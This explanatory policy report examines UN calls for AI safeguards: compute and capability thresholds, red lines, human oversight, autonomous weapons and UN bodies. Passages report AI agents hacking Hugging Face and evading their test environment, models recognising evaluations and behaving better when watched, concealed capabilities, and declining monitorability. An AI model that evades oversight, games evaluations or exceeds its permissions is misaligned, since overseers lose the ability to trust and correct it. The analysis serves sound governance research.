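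By contrast, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 was closely verified. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years while inspectors from the other side watched. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. This history bears on a question Guterres left open, which is how rivals could accept common guardrails before they trust one another. The two governments did not trust each other when they began, but they could accept the treaty's limits because each could inspect the other.

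The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia, based on American intelligence, of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty gave Washington no way to stop the alleged violation except to leave, and it withdrew in 2019. Karpf raises the same problem, on a smaller scale, with embedded evaluators. Missiles were also easier to control than AI will be, because a missile that burned in front of inspectors was gone, while a developer that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have kept a copy.

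## When more powerful AI systems should need stronger safeguards

Guterres asked governments to work out when increasingly powerful systems need stronger safeguards, but he did not say how powerful a system must be to need them. In November he said that safety measures must keep pace with the technology's development and deployment (Emirates 24|7, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026), but he did not say how to tell whether they had fallen behind.

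Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed three kinds of rule. A computing threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a system, and usually triggers tests and reports. A capability threshold depends on what the system can do, and triggers safeguards that match the danger. A red line forbids a use or a behaviour, whatever the system's power.

### Computing thresholds

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations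 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives developers this formula for large models that use all their parameters on every token.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations. That would take 100,000 H100 chips about 35 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its developer must publish a report on how it handles catastrophic risks, and companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue must meet further requirements.

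Both thresholds still apply. The EU amended its act in July 2026 but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. California must review its definition every year, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The formula puts two real models on different sides of the EU's threshold:

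| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Multiple of EU threshold | Multiple of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.3 | 0.03 |

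Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, as many as the model in the worked example, but uses only a small part of them to process each token. Its main training run therefore took about a fortieth as much computing power.

The true figure in the worked example could also be on either side of California's threshold, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, which gives a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers also need rules about what to count. If a developer uses a model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the computing power for all 100. But it need not count failed experiments if their only use was what its staff learned from them.

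The Commission itself calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. When California's department reviews the definition, it must consider whether developers can make such an estimate in advance, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

These thresholds become outdated as companies spend more on training and more ordinary models cross them. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, cited a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about 10 models would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2026, with rapid growth after that. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold, which dated from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission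 to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 10<sup>25</sup> after 27 months. Models also do better now when they work longer on each question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that extra work.

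Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted the EU to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold while also giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

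EU law allows exceptions in both directions, and both depend on someone being able to measure what a model can do. A company above the threshold can argue that its model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the act's Article 51, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable, including after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The panel's members started only in June 2026. In late November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

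### Capability thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Separate programs began to scan conversations and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also tightened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy.

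The trial was small, and a good plan on paper is still far from a working weapon, because laboratory work takes skills that a written answer may not supply. Anthropic's precaution makes sense given this uncertainty, because a company that waited for proof would have to wait until somebody had come close to building a weapon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice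 cause severe harm.

The two companies used similar reasoning but set different thresholds. OpenAI's wording covers making a weapon, while Anthropic's also covers using one and includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI also set levels for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for them. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is important because if testers instead compare each new model with whatever help is already freely available, including earlier AI, every model may add only a little while the total danger keeps growing.

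Each company also judges for itself whether "significantly" and "meaningfully" apply to its own product. The same model could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another, without either breaking its own rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they did not promise to define the same ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Companies already accept the idea of a threshold, but Guterres would need them to agree on what it should be.

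Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would combine the two kinds of threshold. Every model above a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block any model whose capabilities the tests showed to be unacceptably risky. Someone would still have to decide which capabilities are too risky, and the companies now define this differently.

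### Red lines

On 22 September 2025, during that year's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio, announced the call at the General Assembly, and Bengio signed it. The call left the exact list to governments, but its organisers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down.

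A graded threshold sets how much care a developer must take before going ahead, while a red line bans the activity however careful the developer is. The EU's AI Act contains both. The 2026 amendment raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The new bans took effect on 2 December and cover AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They apply equally to cheap image apps and frontier systems.

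Those are bans on uses, which people can obey by deciding not to do something. A ban on an AI system's behaviour is harder to obey. Most lists of red lines for AI behaviour would forbid breaking into other people's computers, and OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A developer that promises its agent will never do this is predicting the behaviour of a system it does not fully understand.

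Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research centre helped to organise the call, would require developers to show that a system will stay within the red lines before they release it. Given what the Scientific Panel found about methods of control, a strict version of his rule might keep most of today's agents off the market. Russell's supporters would accept that for the sake of safety, but his critics would say it amounts to a pause.

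Bans on particular uses of AI are the easiest rules to agree on, because a government gives up little by renouncing something it doesn't want to do anyway. That is why Amodei thought a ban on making biological weapons with AI was the most feasible deal with authoritarian governments. But a country could respect every ban on the list and still release ever stronger systems with hardly any testing. Guterres has asked for both bans and graded safeguards. He has demanded that machines never make life-and-death decisions, and his September remark about increasingly powerful systems implies that safeguards should get stronger as systems do. In late November, five weeks before the signatories' deadline, he was still asking the Security Council for a multilateral framework.

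### A small model as capable as a large one

Developers often train a small model on text written by a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the worked example writes 1 trillion tokens. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A small model with 30 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and 9 trillion others, which takes another 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> is well under the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations used to train the large model do not count toward this total.

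If the small model acquired most of its teacher model's knowledge of viruses, a computing threshold would not cover it. A capability threshold would, but only if someone tested the model, and Amodei's plan and similar plans use computing power to decide which models to test. A ban on building weapons with AI covers models of every size but provides no warning before someone violates it.

### A system that never leaves the company

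A computing threshold works best here because it depends on how much computing power a developer uses, regardless of sales. California's definition covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

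The EU's position is less clear. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules apply to models on the market, and the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only helps its staff build the next one, which is the use that most worries Amodei and others.

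How well a capability threshold works depends largely on when the model is tested. If a company tests only before release, it may use a model internally for months without testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were still being evaluated. A ban on such behaviour would have applied to them from the first day, but outsiders could not have enforced it until they learned of the attack.

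### A model that recognises a test

Both Coxon and the Scientific Panel reported that models notice when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured how well they do this by asking them whether each of 1,000 records came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well out of date.

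Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then acts differently, and some evidence suggests that models do. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, so its earlier good results had come partly from recognising that it was being tested.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, even a large number of tests may show very little. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 of every 100 situations it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. If it recognised none of them, evaluators would expect 10 violations in 1,000 tests. Because it recognises 90 per cent, they would expect only one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that they would see none.

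A model might also hide an ability, which could make it appear to fall below a capability threshold. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied this by training models to perform badly unless the question contained a password. A little further training on good answers often restored the hidden ability, even without the password. Evaluators can use this method to look for concealed abilities if the developer lets them retrain the model and they already have good answers to train it on. But the researchers had built the concealment themselves, and a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might resist the extra training.

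Evaluators can also build tests from records of real work, so that the model has less to recognise as a test, or monitor the model after release, when its actions have real effects. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. Counting operations is the only measure here that the model cannot influence by behaving well in a test, because the chips have already done the work. This is a good reason to keep a computing threshold even though it measures danger badly.

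### An openly released model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer cannot take those copies back, and the programs that scan conversations on its own servers do not cover copies running elsewhere. Users can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, researchers did this to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

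A developer therefore has to make the whole decision before release, and its tests should allow for what others will do to the model later. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Even that version did not reach OpenAI's High level. This was a much better test than questioning the finished model, but it covered only the methods OpenAI knew at the time, and anyone with a copy can apply better ones for years to come.

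EU law relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk, so much depends on where the threshold for systemic risk is set. The main training run of Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot published, fell below it. If the Commission lowered the threshold or designated the model, it could impose duties on Moonshot but could not retrieve the copies already downloaded. A red line can still bind the people who use such a model after its release, and it may be the only one of the three that can.

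### Acting too early and acting too late

Some people think it is too soon to fix any of these lines in law. Amodei says he thought so too in 2023 and 2024. It was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but much less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, still favours that restraint. Its paper *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones, but says even its definition of a frontier model could be improved.

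The EU's threshold partly supports this objection, since many experts considered it outdated within two years. But if a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas a dangerous model that it misses may get no outside scrutiny.

Waiting is also riskier the faster the technology improves. If a law takes two years to pass, the length of task that agents can complete alone will have grown between 11-fold and 64-fold by then, at the pace the Scientific Panel cited. Lawmakers who wait for certainty about the risks may not have it until a disaster happens.

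*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says California tries to escape this "evidence dilemma" by making its first rules produce the missing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The knowledge gained can then support stricter rules. This answers much of the objection, because a duty to disclose does little damage if the threshold is in the wrong place, although a power to block a model would need a better threshold.

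Amodei now wants the government to have that power, because he thinks "the risks are clearly here". His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws showed how much damage frontier AI could do to banks and infrastructure. Anthropic could gain from rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones, though his plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own products. He still objects to going further now, writing that AI might one day need controls like those on nuclear material, but that governments should not design them yet.

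Setting a threshold early is less risky if there is a fixed date for reviewing it. California's threshold is reviewed every year, although the legislature can ignore the advice. The EU's act requires the Commission to change its threshold "when necessary", without giving a date.

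## What human oversight of AI requires

Guterres did not say what the "stronger safeguards" for powerful systems should be. Most proposals include human oversight, but the phrase can mean three different arrangements:

- Approval: a person accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect, as a doctor does when signing a prescription that software has drafted.
- Intervention: the system acts on its own while a person watches and can correct or stop it, as a pilot does while the autopilot flies.
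- Institutional supervision: a regulator, court or inspectorate checks the organisation that builds or runs the system, usually without seeing individual decisions.

An organisation can have one form of oversight without the others. Airlines answer to strict regulators, yet nobody approves each movement of the autopilot. A bank clerk may approve every loan refusal a program suggests, although no regulator has examined the program.

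### What Guterres has asked for

Guterres has asked for human approval of decisions that could ruin or end a life. When he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he said of justice, health care and policing that "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer", according to the United Nations text. Read literally, this goes too far, because a patient with an implanted defibrillator could die waiting for a doctor to approve a shock. The device detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers the shock within seconds. Guterres probably meant decisions that leave a person time to think, such as whom to arrest.

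Guterres has said least about intervention. In the same speech he said that AI systems were writing code, acting online and "making choices with less and less human oversight". Operators of such agents can't approve every step, so they need a way to notice trouble and step in. His proposals that day included one rule on intervention, for systems that children use. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to a person.

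Guterres's calls for accountability mostly concern institutional supervision. In Geneva he called for independent oversight of AI that children can access, and in November for independent oversight of AI risk in general. He often compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he says earned public trust because society held their makers to account. His demand on 16 September for "transparent, accountable" AI best fits this sense of accountability.

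Paraphrases can hide which kind of oversight a speaker wants. UN Geneva (2024) listed "human oversight in decision-making" among the questions Guterres raised at the Security Council in December 2024. The demands it quotes are for international guardrails and for military AI that respects humanitarian and human rights law, although the paraphrase sounds like it means human approval of decisions.

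### The ban he wants on autonomous weapons

Guterres is firmest about weapons. In Geneva he defined "killer robots" as machines that select and engage a target and take a life "without human control and judgment". He called them morally repugnant and politically unacceptable, and said international law must ban them. He had used almost the same words in 2018. In September 2025 he asked the Security Council for a binding agreement "by next year" (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*).

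His definition does not cover all automatic weapons. Many warships carry guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Because these guns are aimed at objects, a ban on machines that take lives would not obviously cover them, though they could still hit an aircraft by mistake. The definition is less clear about a drone that picks its own human targets while a soldier watches and can call it off but does not approve each target. A treaty that counted this as human control would permit much more than one that did not.

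Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026) but ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

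The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

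Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because after more than ten years of talks the experts now have a text to write and a date to finish it, but the countries most able to build these weapons have promised nothing. Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty.

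Russia's legal argument is partly right. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, so a machine that cannot tell them apart is illegal to use among civilians. But the law does not clearly require a person to choose each target. The case for a new treaty is strongest for a machine that can make this distinction, because existing law might allow it. Guterres objects to that machine too, because he thinks it is wrong for any machine to decide to take a life.

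Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention. This happened with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, when the consensus rule prevented a ban. Canada started separate talks, and 122 countries signed a ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries near Russia have recently left. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could come sooner, but it would probably bind few of the governments that Guterres most needs to persuade.

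Its supporters could also ask for something narrower. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law blog on 3 December, argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Such a ban would still allow weapons that attack missiles, ships or radar stations. It would also be close to Guterres's own definition, and soldiers could apply it without first settling what "control" means.

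### The Security Council speech of 24 November

Three days after the conference ended, Guterres told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He again urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement, which they had just declined to do. Xinhua's account of the speech mentions no new deadline.

Most of Guterres's remarks about the battlefield concerned systems less autonomous than killer robots. He said today's wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that algorithms were reportedly shaping life-and-death decisions, from gathering intelligence to selecting targets. Armed groups as well as states could obtain these capabilities. He said AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". That warning applies even when a person approves every strike, because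 the person can blame the software and the software's maker can blame the person.

Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the same meeting that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control, the ICRC reports. Human control of AI had also come up when Trump met China's President Xi that month. The principle is popular, but governments disagree about what it requires.

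Guterres reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and he also called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe". Reserving only the decision would still allow AI to search satellite data for signs of an attack, and a president with a few minutes to respond might have to rely almost entirely on its results. Keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would rule out that use as well.

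A Soviet false alarm shows the danger of that second arrangement. On 26 September 1983, an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov was useful because he had other information and reason to doubt the machine. It would be much harder for an officer to doubt a system that had been right for twenty years.

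### Four conditions

Petrov's case suggests what a person needs in order to oversee a machine in more than name:

- Time to reach a judgement before the action takes effect, or before its effects become irreversible.
- Information that does not come only from the system under review.
- Competence in the task, and knowledge of how this particular system tends to fail.
- Power to stop the system, which requires a control that works and superiors who will accept its use.

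All four are necessary, because overseers can't intervene without a working control, even if they have the expertise and time, and the control doesn't help if they can't tell when to use it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. But the act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, the area that worries Guterres most.

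### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Suppose a targeting system shows an operator a name, a location and a recommendation to strike, and the operator has 20 seconds to approve it. On paper this is the strictest form of oversight, because no strike happens without a human decision. But 20 seconds is long enough only to read the screen, not to look for evidence the system missed. The operator may know a great deal about weapons but not how the software chose this person. He can refuse, but a commander who wants hundreds of targets a week may ask why he keeps refusing.

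The figure comes from *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's disputed account of the war in Gaza, published by +972 Magazine in 2024. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Abraham wrote that the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

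One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 in under six hours, while spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours. If 100 of the 1,000 are mistakes and a hurried reviewer catches 20, 80 mistakes remain. An army that adopts an AI targeting system for its speed has a strong reason to keep reviews short, because careful review would give up much of that speed.

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to defer to automated advice even in work they know well. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

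| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group was right only 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is rough because the group had only five people. Still, these specialists had the original image in front of them, which is more independent information than many targeting officers get.

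Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course on a new system could leave them more trusting of it than no course would.

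### A few people and thousands of agents

Approval becomes impossible when a few people supervise thousands of agents. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and that would not include any of the actions the agents took.

Supervisors therefore have to rely on intervention, usually with another AI system monitoring the agents and raising an alarm. Suppose the agents take a million actions in a day and 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. Three supervisors working eight hours each would have less than nine seconds per alarm, so they would be no better off than the targeting officer.

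A better monitor that wrongly flagged only 1 harmless action in 10,000 and still caught 90 per cent of the harmful ones would raise about 190 alarms, leaving people more than seven minutes to review each. Human oversight of agents is therefore limited by how accurately monitoring identifies the actions that people need to check.

Alarms also change how people watch. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events on their instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. A supervisor who trusts an automated monitor will probably overlook much of what it fails to flag.

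The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, reported on 2 December 2026 that AI agents are getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The researchers found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute had warned in May that this might happen.

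A common way to monitor an AI agent is to have another AI model read its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls the ability to track agents "ever more critical" for AI safety. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The information that supervisors depend on is getting worse while agents take on more work, although this does not mean that monitoring has stopped working. Hiring more supervisors would not restore that information.

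Supervisors of agents have one advantage over targeting officers, because they can often pause a program with little disruption and restart it an hour later. Developers can also make agents ask permission before the few steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending money, and let them do the rest while a person watches. Combining approval and intervention in this way is more realistic than Guterres's rule that humans decide everything important. It fails if an agent can get around the permission system, as the agents at OpenAI got around their test environment.

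### When human review makes things worse

Human review can cause deaths when the machine is better at the task. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Their automatic collision-avoidance systems signalled the first crew to climb and the second to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him while the second crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the automatic system if a controller contradicts it.

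As in the accident, people often fail to improve on machines. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, there will be more tasks of the second kind. Some supporters of autonomous weapons similarly argue that frightened or vengeful soldiers kill people whom a machine might spare.

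The collision system shows that a person should defer to a machine only under demanding conditions. It does one narrow task, engineers have tested it extensively, and both aircraft are trying to avoid the collision. In war, the enemy tries to deceive the system, circumstances change, and an army may never learn whether the person it killed was a fighter, so nobody can be confident that the machine is better. The experiments are also stronger evidence against hurried or uninformed review than against review in general, since a person who knows something the machine doesn't can still improve the result.

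Guterres's moral objection to killer robots is that a person must make the decision to kill and answer for it, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Anyone who agrees has to accept that this rule might one day lead to more civilian deaths. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters would drop the rule once the machines were accurate enough. Better weapons tests could narrow the disagreement about accuracy, but not this moral one.

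Requiring someone to answer for an AI system's decisions can also put the blame on a person who had little control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who absorbs blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A targeting officer with 20 seconds to approve a target is one example. His approval gives everyone else the alibi that Guterres warned about, so a purely formal check may leave less accountability than if the army admitted that the machine had decided.

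Institutional supervision can help here, because an outside body can check whether the person at the screen makes any difference. Inspectors could plant mistakes in the system's advice and record whether operators catch them. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of ordinary luggage. The same test could be given to targeting officers in a simulator, or to the people who supervise AI agents. It would be more informative than counting how often operators reject the system's advice, since a low number could mean that they defer or that the system is nearly always right. If an operator approves 40 out of 50 planted mistakes, the army or company should not be allowed to describe that operator's review as oversight.

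## What the United Nations can do about AI

Inspectors need authority to enter a building to check whether human oversight works there. Guterres wants governments to grant that authority together, but the UN can rarely compel anyone to act.

### What each organ can do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations, but it controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies even if a great power objects. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, which then binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1996 it adopted a complete ban on nuclear tests by 158 votes to 3, after India blocked the text at talks in Geneva where every country had to agree. Thirty years later the ban is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and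 China, have not. An AI treaty adopted this way could also stall at ratification.

The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state. Each needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in 2004, obliges every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. A similar resolution could oblige every country to outlaw the use of AI to make biological weapons, the ban that Amodei considers most feasible. But the five permanent members gave up very little by passing Resolution 1540, since none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the United States and China, which lead the field, and either could veto it.

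Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can bring to the Security Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. Guterres did so over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. Otherwise he can only make proposals and issue invitations, which nobody has to accept. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reported that President Xi and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa stayed away from high-level week in 2026.

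### The Scientific Panel

The UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, grew out of the work of an advisory group that Guterres set up in 2023. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly founded them on 26 August 2025, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

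The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does not run experiments and cannot demand data from companies. It must deliver an annual summary report that informs policy but does not prescribe it. It can also issue shorter briefs between reports, such as the one on AI agents that Guterres had with him in September.

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the Panel. Guterres drew up the list, which could include no more than two people from any country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining. Many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the United States would not cede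 authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

That complaint is odd because the Panel cannot regulate anyone. A more serious weakness is that one official picked every member, so a government that distrusts him has a reason to distrust the Panel's science too. The limit on members per country and the Panel's practice of publishing only what its members broadly agree on both reduce this problem.

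### The Global Dialogue

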